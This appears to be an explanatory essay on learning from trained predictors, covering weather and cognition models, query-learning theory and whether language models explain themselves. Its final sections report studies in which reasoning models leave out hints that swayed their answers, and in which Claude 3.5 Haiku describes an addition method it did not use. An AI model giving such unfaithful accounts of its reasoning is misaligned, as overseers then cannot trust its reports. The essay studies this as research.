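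They extended the search to a 2025 foundation model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings from many mice. It let them question modelled versions of neurons whose wiring other researchers had mapped. They found that neurons receiving a connection were more invariant than the neurons sending it, and that less invariant neurons formed more connections. Nobody could test these results by showing the real neurons new images, because mapping the wiring had meant slicing the brain for electron microscopy. But the wiring offers a partial check, because invariances that were only a quirk of the model would be unlikely to line up with the mapped connections.

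### Disturbing a weather model

Meteorologists cannot rerun last winter with a warmer ocean, so they would like to experiment on a trained weather model instead. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, first tested whether such a model responds to a disturbance as the atmosphere would. They used Pangu-Weather, which was trained on global weather records for 1979 to 2017. The model might have learned how air moves, or only which weather patterns tend to follow one another. Disturbing the air in one place can help tell these apart. In the real atmosphere, the effects spread outwards at limited speeds, but nothing in the training required the model to reproduce this. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to change the forecast everywhere at once.

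They needed a baseline in which nothing else was happening. They took the average state of the atmosphere for a season, written x̄. If N is the model's forecast for one time step, N(x̄) differs from x̄, because the model forecasts some change even from an average state. They subtracted that change at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and f is a steady push that they used in only one experiment. Without any disturbance the atmosphere stays at x̄ indefinitely, so every change in the output comes from the disturbance.

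In the hardest test, they lowered one pressure surface by 100 metres over the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. Physics predicts that air will start to flow towards the low, and that the Earth's rotation will turn the flow until it runs around the low. After one hour, the model's wind was blowing inwards at about 5 metres per second. By three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise. By six hours it ran nearly parallel to the contours of the low, whose depth had shrunk to 58 metres. The timing is reasonable, since the direction in which a free pendulum swings takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn at that latitude.

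For hurricanes, they varied the strength of a weak low-pressure system in the tropical Atlantic. Systems less than about 5 hectopascals below the surrounding pressure did not intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a strong system died away. Depth alone therefore does not explain the first result, because if it did, the strong system would have grown even without moisture.

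Steady heating of 0.1 degrees per day over part of the tropics set off waves that grew for 20 days and reached both hemispheres, with a stronger effect in the winter hemisphere. A disturbance off Japan produced a train of winter storms, with small polar lows behind it. When Hakim and Masanam repeated the Japan experiment from a summer baseline, the storms were much weaker and no polar lows appeared. In all four experiments, the effects spread from the source, contrary to their initial hypothesis.

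Meteorologists already knew how each experiment should turn out, so the results are evidence about Pangu-Weather and add nothing new about the atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with earlier research and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. They call the match qualitative, "if not quantitative". For new questions, they suggest trying many ideas on the trained model, which is fast and easy to set up, and repeating the promising ones on a physics-based model. A physics-based model also differs from the real atmosphere, but people can read its equations. The experiments used average states with a single disturbance, which lie outside Pangu-Weather's training data, so its good forecasts of ordinary weather are weaker evidence that it is reliable there.

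### Letting the model show where a theory fails

In all these cases, the questioner had to decide where to look. Scientific regret minimisation uses the predictive model to help decide. It starts from a theory that people can read and looks for cases that the theory predicts badly but the model predicts well. In machine learning, "regret" is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Here it refers to errors that the theory could have avoided.

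Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. They used 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted one penalty if saving that side meant swerving and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. If the totals are v₁ and v₂, the predicted probability of saving the first side is e^v₁ / (e^v₁ + e^v₂). The theory had 22 parameters, while the predictive model, a neural network, had over 3,000.

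The usual way to improve a theory is to look at where it disagrees most with the data. When the data cover millions of different dilemmas, some of the largest disagreements will be due to noise. The theory's average squared error on the data equals its average squared distance from the truth plus the variance of the noise, and improving the theory can't reduce that variance. A network trained on enough data can be closer to the truth than the individual data points are, so comparing the theory with the network can show more accurately what the theory lacks.

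The theory's largest disagreement with the data was almost certainly due to an error in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, while the theory had predicted 11.5%. A psychologist might have spent months trying to explain the gap. But the network predicted 16.8%, close to the theory, and in all 44 similar dilemmas that Agrawal and colleagues found, only 11% to 26% of participants chose to kill the people.

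Many of the theory's largest disagreements with the network, by contrast, concerned a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, where saving the person meant swerving. In one such dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The theory's penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving had together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that people come before animals whatever the circumstances. A second group of errors suggested a preference for the young over the old. They added six such principles in the first round, and the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.0%. After three more rounds it reached 76.8%, matching the network's.

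These gains are small, partly because people disagree. Even predicting the majority answer to each dilemma in the data gets only 80.4% of the choices right. Each round also made the theory longer, and the last one added terms for combinations of three conditions, which are harder to reason with than "people before animals". The better argument for the method is that it led to findings that held up with new participants. Agrawal and colleagues ran three experiments with their predictions registered in advance. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were significant. In the second, people tended to excuse children who crossed illegally on their own, but less so when an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show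 no difference showed none. The third confirmed all eight predictions about how people judge a pedestrian when there is no crossing signal.

### One cycle with Centaur

Regret minimisation normally needs a large data set for each task to train the predictive model. Binz and colleagues proposed using Centaur as that model for any task that can be described in text. Training Centaur added parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's and took about five days on one processor. The fit figures in *Centaur* imply that it gives a typical probability of about 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 57% for the specialised cognitive models. It still predicted choices better than those models when researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets.

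*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) works through a full cycle. Participants chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of varying reliability. Earlier researchers had considered three strategies, including counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently.

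Binz and colleagues gave the data to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its explanations was that people count the positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team wrote this as a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7, better than the three earlier strategies but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

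In each of the ten choices where Centaur's predictions beat the theory's by the most, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but with the approval of a more reliable expert. The theory cannot account for these choices because it uses the more reliable expert's rating only when both products have the same number of positive ratings.

A weighted average replaced the either-or rule. Counting gives each expert a weight of 1. Following the best expert gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the first expert outweighs the other three together. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets how much following the best expert matters for a given person.

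Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. B wins by 2 to 1 if we count experts, and the old theory always favours it. A wins by 1 to 0.75 if we weight the experts by expertise. A person with σ = 0.5 gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1.375, so B is the more likely choice. If σ = 0.9, B scores only 0.875 and A becomes more likely. Anyone can work this out on paper, and can see without calculating that people who trust expertise more will go against the majority more often.

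The new theory scored 71.7, the same as Centaur. It also changed the conclusion of the original comparison, which had favoured a fixed weighting of the experts over a mixture of strategies.

Binz and colleagues scored the new theory on the same participants whose choices had suggested it. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, they skipped the last step of the procedure, which is to test the theory on new participants. The participants they used came from the tenth left out of Centaur's training, so Centaur had probably learned from other people doing the same task. It may be a less useful guide to a task it wasn't trained on.

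*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a system that finds the pattern in the errors and revises the theory without human input. The resulting theories predict as well as Centaur and remain readable. But Agrawal and colleagues gave a reason for keeping a person at this step. Medical-imaging models have learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and a person choosing the new terms can reject a regularity like that.

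### Criticisms of Centaur

Xie and Zhu conclude in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, and it did worse than them on some other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

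Researchers at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They changed Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it does best. With the instructions removed, it still predicted better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also did so when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", which a system that followed instructions would have obeyed. With everything removed except the choices, it predicted better than the cognitive models on two tasks. However, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it does use information about the task. The researchers add that their results do not rule out the general approach.

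Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues tested whether Centaur behaves like a person in unusual conditions. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, they found that it could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody can trust the model beyond its training data. But *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's simulated data as often hard to tell from human behaviour. Both can be right if the resemblance holds for tasks like those in the training data but not for others.

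A further objection would apply even if Centaur behaved like a person everywhere. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not successful explanation, and that psychologists would still not know what they had learned. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and the same approach could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted people's responses in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it does not answer the objection that the same training would have worked on something else.

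The two sides disagree less on the main point than the titles suggest. Binz and colleagues write that the next step should be to translate Centaur into a unified theory, so they accept that it is not one yet. Binz has also suggested using it to try out experiments before running them on people. Some of the sceptics in Science's coverage (2025) see value in the data set behind Centaur.

The lack of a theory is only a minor problem for regret minimisation, because the method uses Centaur only to find errors and the final theory has to fit human choices by itself. A more serious problem is that Centaur may predict a choice well because of the choices before it. The theory's error on that choice may then reflect a habit of repeating answers rather than how people weigh evidence. In the product experiment, the ten errors shared a pattern in the experts' ratings, which makes this explanation less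 likely. A proper test would have new participants choose between products on which the best expert disagrees with the majority.

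## How many questions would it take?

The biologist in the 20-gene example found the rule with 42 of the more than one million possible queries, by assuming that switching a gene on never stops growth. Computer scientists who study learning from queries can calculate how many queries such an assumption saves. They have also found kinds of rules that take many queries to learn, however well the questioner chooses them.

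### What a yes/no answer can rule out

Suppose the biologist has a list of N candidate rules, exactly one of which matches the model. Each query divides the list into rules that predict growth for that cell and rules that do not. In the worst case, the matching rule is in the larger group, so the answer eliminates at most half of the candidates. Finding the matching rule then takes at least log₂ N queries, where log₂ N is the number of times N must be halved to reach one.

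If the biologist assumes nothing about the rule, any of the 2^1,048,576 growth tables could be correct, so the minimum is 1,048,576 answers, one for each combination. If the biologist skips even one combination, two rules that disagree about it will still fit every answer.

Now suppose that growth depends on at most three genes, but the biologist does not know which ones. Three genes have eight on/off combinations, so each trio has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Of these, 38 ignore at least one gene, leaving 218 that depend on all three.

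| Genes that matter | Ways to choose them | Rules for each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 190 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 218 | 248,520 |

The list now has 250,462 rules. Since log₂ 250,462 is about 17.9, the biologist needs at least 18 answers instead of more than a million.

### Finding three genes by halving

The biologist can quickly find a gene that matters from any two cells with different outcomes. The model predicts growth with all 20 genes on and no growth with all of them off. If the biologist starts with every gene off and switches them on in order, the prediction must change to growth at some point. A query with genes 1 to 10 on shows which half of the list to search, and each further query halves what remains, so five queries are always enough for 20 genes.

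| Query | Genes switched on | Growth? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 20 | Yes | |
| 2 | None | No | |
| 3 | 1–10 | Yes | |
| 4 | 1–5 | No | |
| 5 | 1–7 | No | |
| 6 | 1–8 | No | |
| 7 | 1–9 | Yes | Gene 9 matters |
| 8 | 9 | No | |
| 9 | 1–4 and 9 | Yes | |
| 10 | 1–2 and 9 | No | |
| 11 | 1–3 and 9 | No | Gene 4 matters |
| 12 | All except 9 | Yes | |
| 13 | 1–8 and 10–15 | Yes | |
| 14 | 1–8 and 10–12 | No | |
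| 15 | 1–8 and 10–13 | No | |
| 16 | 1–8 and 10–14 | No | Gene 15 matters |
| 17 | 15 | No | |
| 18 | 9 and 15 | No | The rule is "4, and either 9 or 15" |

The cells in queries 6 and 7 differ only in gene 9, so gene 9 matters. To find another gene, the biologist needs two cells with the same setting of gene 9 but different outcomes. The cells in queries 7 and 8 are such a pair, and halving between them leads to gene 4. The cells in queries 6 and 12 lead to gene 15 in the same way. By assumption no other gene matters, so the biologist only needs the outcome for each of the eight settings of genes 4, 9 and 15. The first 16 queries happen to cover six of them, and the last two queries cover the rest.

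Eighteen queries match the theoretical minimum, but the biologist was lucky. If the rule had been "4 and 15 on, and 9 off", neither the full cell nor the empty one would have grown. The biologist would have had to find a growing cell before the halving could start, and only one cell in eight grows under that rule.

*Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) studies the general case, in which at most d of n variables matter. Suppose the biologist has never queried a cell with genes 2, 5 and 11 all on, and every answer so far is "does not grow". These answers fit both the rule "the cell never grows" and the rule "the cell grows only if 2, 5 and 11 are all on". A method that must find the right rule without relying on chance must therefore be prepared to try every setting of every group of d variables, which takes at least on the order of 2^d × log n queries.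 Each extra gene that matters doubles this number, but doubling the total number of genes from 20 to 40 only raises log₂ n from 4.3 to 5.3.

Bshouty and Costa's bounds also show that a questioner needs fewer queries when each one can depend on earlier answers. If the method can also make random choices, about d log n + 2^d queries are enough. If the questioner has to write the whole list in advance, the minimum is about 2^d × log n. With ten relevant genes out of 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 1,100 queries compared with 10,200.

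### Why the number of rules is not enough

Suppose the cell grows whenever an odd number of genes from some unknown set are on. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such sets, so identifying the right one takes at least 20 answers. Twenty are enough, because the biologist can switch on one gene at a time, with the rest off, and the cell grows exactly when that gene belongs to the set.

Now suppose that the cell grows for one exact combination of the 20 genes and no other. There are again 1,048,576 candidate rules, so the bit count still gives a minimum of 20 answers. But each "does not grow" eliminates only one candidate, so finding the combination can take 1,048,575 queries. The biologist can get near that minimum only if there are questions that split the remaining candidates roughly in half.

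A rule that takes few questions to find may be hard to use when only part of it is known. If the odd-number rule involves 12 genes, someone who knows only 11 of them can predict a random cell's growth no better than by tossing a coin. In the original cell, by contrast, someone who knows only about gene 4 can predict growth correctly seven times in eight.

### Asking whether a rule is right

Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) distinguishes several kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks about one case and gets a yes or no. Every query so far has been of this kind. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, a case in which the rule and the truth disagree.

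A counterexample can convey much more than one bit. In principle, the biologist could propose a composite rule that predicts, for each cell, whatever most of the remaining candidates predict. Any counterexample would then eliminate at least half of them, so 17 such proposals would be enough for the 250,462 rules. But working out the majority prediction is impractical for most long lists of candidates.

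Angluin gives a practical method for rules in which switching a gene on never stops growth. The biologist first proposes that the cell never grows. Suppose the counterexample is the cell with all 20 genes on. The biologist switches off one gene at a time and leaves it off unless growth stops. Gene 4 has to go back on. Gene 9 stays off because gene 15 can take its place, and gene 15 then has to stay on. After 20 membership queries the biologist has a minimal combination, "4 and 15", and proposes it as the rule. The next counterexample is a cell with genes 4 and 9 on and gene 15 off, which leads to "4 and 9" in the same way. The third proposal, "4 and 15, or 4 and 9", is correct. For a rule over n genes with m minimal combinations, the method needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries, or 3 and 40 here.

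Without counterexamples, the same kind of rule can take exponentially more queries to learn. Suppose the genes form ten pairs, and the biologist already knows that the cell grows whenever both genes of any pair are on. It also grows when every member of an unknown team is on, and the team has one gene from each pair. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible teams. Only a cell with exactly the right ten genes on reveals the team, because any cell with more genes on contains a full pair and grows anyway. Each membership query can therefore eliminate only one team, and the biologist may need 1,023 of them. A single equivalence query about the ten pairs would return the team as its counterexample. With 20 pairs, the biologist may need 1,048,575 membership queries, but still only one equivalence query.

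### L*, for rules about sequences

Some models predict what happens after a sequence of events of any length. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns the rule behind such predictions if a finite automaton can express it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves from state to state with each event. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) explains that the learner asks membership queries about particular sequences and equivalence queries about whole automata.

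Suppose a model predicts whether a microbe is alive after any series of hot and cold days, and the hidden rule is that two hot days in a row kill it. The L* algorithm treats two histories as the same state until it finds a series of further days that would leave the microbe alive after one history and dead after the other. It first queries the model about the empty history, one hot day and one cold day. The microbe is alive in all three cases, so L* proposes a machine with one state, in which the microbe never dies.

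The counterexample is "hot, hot". L* adds this sequence and its beginning, "hot", to its table of histories. The microbe is alive both at the start and after one hot day, but a hot day next would kill it only if it had already had one. L* therefore adds a column for one more hot day.

| History | Alive now? | Alive after one more hot day? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | Yes |
| Hot | Yes | No |
| Hot, hot | No | No |

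Each of the three different rows represents a state. L* then extends each history by a day to find out which state comes next. For example, "hot, cold" gives the same answers as the empty history, so a cold day undoes the effect of one hot day. If an extension had given a new row, L* would have added another state. The second proposal is correct, for a total of 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

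*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, credits Angluin's algorithm with founding some of the most powerful techniques for exact learning. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. With membership queries alone, nobody can be sure of the rule, because the microbe might behave differently after a longer sequence than any they have tried. Even with a known limit on the number of states, the rule can be hard to find. A machine with 22 states can respond to only one exact series of 20 hot and cold days, and finding that series can take 1,048,575 queries.

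### Testing a rule on random cases

A trained model only outputs predictions, so the biologist cannot use it to check a proposed rule directly. The biologist can imitate an equivalence query by drawing cells at random and comparing the rule's prediction with the model's for each cell. Any cell on which the predictions differ is a counterexample.

If no disagreement appears, the biologist can calculate how wrong the rule might still be. A rule that errs on a share ε of cells passes q independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^q, so a rule that errs on 1% of cells passes 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. About 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rule errs on under 1% of cells drawn in the same way. The number of tests needed is the same for 20 genes as for 20,000. A biologist who tests several rules in turn has more chances to accept a bad one, so Angluin increases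 the number of tests with each proposal. For three proposals, about 410 tests each would keep the total risk of accepting a bad rule under 5%.

The condition "drawn in the same way" matters a great deal. Random tests would soon show that the rule "the cell grows when gene 4 is on" is wrong, but the rule would pass every test if the biologist drew only cells with a single gene off. Random testing also misses rare exceptions. If the cell grows for only one exact combination of genes on and off, the rule "the cell never grows" will almost certainly pass 300 random tests because it is wrong for fewer than one cell in a million, but that cell may be the one the biologist cares about.

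Researchers still use this substitute. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) runs L* with random walks, which try sequences of inputs to find a counterexample. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) adapts the theory to less demanding uses. It assumes that counterexamples are not chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, and it lets the learner stop before the rule is exactly right.

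Someone with access to a network's parameters could try to prove that a rule always holds instead of testing it on samples. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that most versions of this problem are co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but every known method for confirming that a rule is correct takes exponential time in the worst case.

Random tests also help when the questioner's assumption is false. If a fourth gene mattered, the 18-query procedure could return a wrong rule without warning. Random tests would probably catch the mistake unless the gene rarely made a difference. Other methods fail more visibly. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) adapts Angluin's algorithm for learning Horn rules, which have the form "if all these conditions hold, so does this one", to question language models. The adaptation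 is needed because the original algorithm may never stop if no set of Horn rules fits the model.

### Rules that an efficient questioner cannot learn

Secret codes provide examples of rules designed to be hard to learn by questioning. In public-key encryption, anyone can encode a message but only the holder of a secret key can decode it. Suppose each message is a single 0 or 1, and the hidden rule is whether a string decodes to 1. A membership query is then a request for the key holder to decode a string of the questioner's choice. Cryptographers have designed systems that stay secure even if an attacker can make many such requests before trying to read a new message. Anyone who could learn the rule efficiently from queries could break the code.

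In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Angluin and Kharitonov used this connection to prove limits on learning. They showed that if one of several mathematical problems, such as factoring certain large numbers, has no efficient solution, then no efficient method can use membership queries to learn every rule that a logical formula of moderate size can express. The same holds for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are close relatives of neural networks. These limits apply even if the learner only has to predict new cases, not state the rule.

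They also studied rules that list alternative combinations, such as "4 on and 9 off, or 6 and 15 on". They showed that if suitable one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), any efficient method that predicts this whole class of rules using membership queries could be replaced by an efficient method that uses only random examples. For rules with few alternatives, however, *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) proves that membership queries are essential if the learner has to state its proposals in the same form.

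In these cases the answers may well contain enough information, but finding the rule from them is hard. By the testing calculation above, with 250,462 candidates, about 1,535 random cells give 95% confidence that every candidate fitting all the answers errs on under 1% of cells. The number of cells needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But someone still has to find a candidate that fits, and for a code that search is as hard as breaking it.

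It is unclear how often this limit matters for models like AlphaFold. Such a model learned its behaviour in a feasible amount of training time, which suggests that another network could learn to imitate much of it from the model's answers. Angluin and Kharitonov's result allows for this, because it rules out only a method that efficiently learns every rule of these kinds.

### Continuous inputs and inexact answers

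Pangu-Weather takes numbers such as pressures and temperatures, which have no short list of settings. Halving still works when only one threshold matters. If a meteorologist knows that a low intensifies only beyond some depth between 0 and 16 hectopascals, six queries locate that threshold to within 0.25 hectopascals. But 20 inputs with only ten levels each already have 10²⁰ combinations, so assumptions about which inputs matter become even more important. L* also requires a finite list of possible events. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the usual automata with ones that accept the long lists of decimal numbers that recurrent networks take as input.

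A numerical answer can give more information than a yes or no. In the earlier example, a cell's genes, pairs and trios each contribute an amount to a total. If the model returned that total, 1,350 queries would reveal every amount. The biologist would switch on each gene alone, then each pair, then each trio, and subtract the contributions already found. Errors accumulate because finding one trio's contribution requires combining seven answers. If the answers have independent errors of similar size, the result is about 2.6 times as uncertain as a single answer.

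Changing one input at a time takes far fewer queries, but it misses interactions between inputs. For each stretch of the cassava DNA, testing every single-letter change takes 1,200 queries, and testing every pair of changes would take another 718,200.

Repeating a question helps with random errors but not with consistent ones. A real cell may grow in one trial and not in the next. If each laboratory answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, it would carry only about 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of answers needed to distinguish the 250,462 rules would rise from 18 to about 34. Most trained predictive models return the same output each time for the same input, so if that output is wrong about the real cell, asking again gives the same mistake.

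### Recent work on neural networks

Researchers have tried to extract symbolic rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that rules extracted after training only approximate the network, and proposes networks that correspond to logical formulas from the start. If every neuron meets a certain condition, a person can read off the exact formula; otherwise the formula is an approximation with a measurable error. The method does not help someone who has to question an existing model.

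*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for combinations of words that affect the output of existing language models. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the effect comes from the two together. SPEX hides different sets of words from the model and records how the output changes. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and that each involves few words.

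SPEX describes the output as a sum of contributions, each tied to a set of words. A contribution changes sign whenever the number of hidden words in its set switches between odd and even, which is the odd-number rule again. SPEX finds the words in a set by hiding several words of the text at once, which takes fewer queries than hiding them one at a time. It chooses which words to hide using patterns from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. For a set of up to five words in a text of 1,000, about 50 patterns replace 1,000 separate tests. Each answer mixes many contributions, so SPEX repeats the patterns on many versions of the text to separate the contributions.

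Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX still needs about 20,000 queries to learn interactions of up to five words among 100. That is a large number, though far smaller than the some 75 million possible sets of five. They noticed that when a combination matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of the closest smaller combinations were also among the most important ones. ProxySPEX fits decision trees, which build up combinations one word at a time, to the model's answers, and it matches SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The saving depends on that pattern, so it would probably disappear for an odd-number rule, where no smaller combination has any effect of its own.

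A computer can easily run two thousand queries, but people may not be able to read the result. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 contributions to match the accuracy of the full set, and each explanation covers a single text. A reader might learn something from the two or three largest contributions, such as the one for "never fails", but little from the rest.

Other researchers want to recover a network's parameters from its answers, and have concentrated on attention heads, components of a language model that compute a weighted average over the words of an input. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that recovering the parameters of a single head takes a number of queries proportional to d², where d is how many numbers represent each word. With several heads, queries cannot determine the parameters without further assumptions.

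Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, get round this by merging heads that always assign the same weights, because no question could separate them. They send the model one altered word followed by m copies of another, and subtract the output for a single unaltered word. The difference is

R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + c₂r₂/(m + r₂) + …

with one term for each head. The numbers r and c depend on that head's parameters. With H heads, the answers for m = 1 to 2H are enough to solve for every r and c. Kim and Kim then repeat this with other words and work out which numbers belong to the same head. In total they need 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For eight heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries to recover 33,280 parameters.

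These counts assume that each answer is exact and can carry any number of bits. If the answers are slightly off, the error in the parameters can be larger by a factor that depends on the model, and Kim and Kim use a two-head example to show that no single limit on this factor covers all models. For deeper networks, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes an earlier claim that the number of queries grows only polynomially, because some neurons almost never switch off and the number of queries needed to expose them can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Even when recovery succeeds, the questioner gets a copy of the parameters, which is as hard to understand as the original.

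## Can the model answer "why" in words?

The most natural way to question a predictor is to ask for its reasons. A language model can answer in words, unlike AlphaFold and Pangu-Weather, which output only protein shapes and weather maps. It may be explaining its own prediction or, like DeepSeek-R1 in the product-choice experiment, data from another source. Either way, the explanation is usually short enough to follow, but it is harder to know what it is evidence of.

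### What the answer could be

Suppose a language model has learned to predict growth in the 20-gene cell. A biologist asks why one cell fails to grow, and the model answers that gene 4 is off, so the cell cannot take in sugar.

The answer may be a report of the model's own computation. In that case, it is a faithful explanation only if the setting of gene 4 led to the prediction. The biologist can test this by switching gene 4 on, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the prediction changes. Someone with access to the model's internals can also alter its representation of gene 4 and check whether the prediction and the explanation change together.

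The answer may also just repeat existing human theory. Language models learn from text that contains many accounts of cells starving without a transporter. To check for this, the biologist can ask a second language model that has never seen the growth data the same question. If it gives the same answer, the first model could have answered without learning anything from the experiments. Such an answer might still be useful to a student, but it would not be new to biologists.

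If nobody has worked out what gene 4 does, the same sentence is a new hypothesis about the world and should be tested in the laboratory. If the hypothesis is right, a cell without gene 4 should grow on a food that enters by another route. The result does not depend on how the model came up with the idea.

One sentence can report the model's reasoning, repeat a textbook and propose a hypothesis all at once, so people easily take evidence for one of these as evidence for another. For example, an answer that agrees with the textbooks sounds credible, but the agreement is no evidence that the model used the textbooks' reasoning.

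### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Reasoning models write out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models can use such text to rationalise an answer that came from a superficial cue in the question, even though the text looks like a report of the computation. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts.

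In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a larger test on reasoning models. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a leaked answer key or a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The chain of thought reported using the hint in about 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

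These percentages are uncertain because another language model has to judge whether each text mentions using the hint, and different judges disagree about the same texts. A later attempt to repeat the measurements on DeepSeek-R1 produced quite different numbers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. So training a model to reason at length seems to make its explanations more faithful, though still far from reliable.

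How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is unhelpful to a scientist, who mostly wants to know which clues made a prediction right. But a model given a helpful hint might have solved the puzzle without it, so its failure to mention the hint is harder to interpret.

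*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, even without a planted hint. One sign is that a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

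All these tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. They can expose an explanation that leaves out something important, but they can't confirm that an explanation is faithful, because it could mention the hint and still misdescribe how the model used it. Parcalabescu and Frank similarly objected in 2024 that existing tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

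### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation with its actual computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

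Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign of it when they traced the model's computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped how it adds only by rewarding correct results.

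The tracing uses a simplified copy of the model, and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried. They therefore checked the memorised fact by intervening on the original model. They used another task in which the fact is active, completing the date of a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers run 1,959 behind the year. When they replaced "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the fact, but one addition problem is little evidence of how often a model's explanations differ from its computations.

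### Can a model detect what researchers plant in it?

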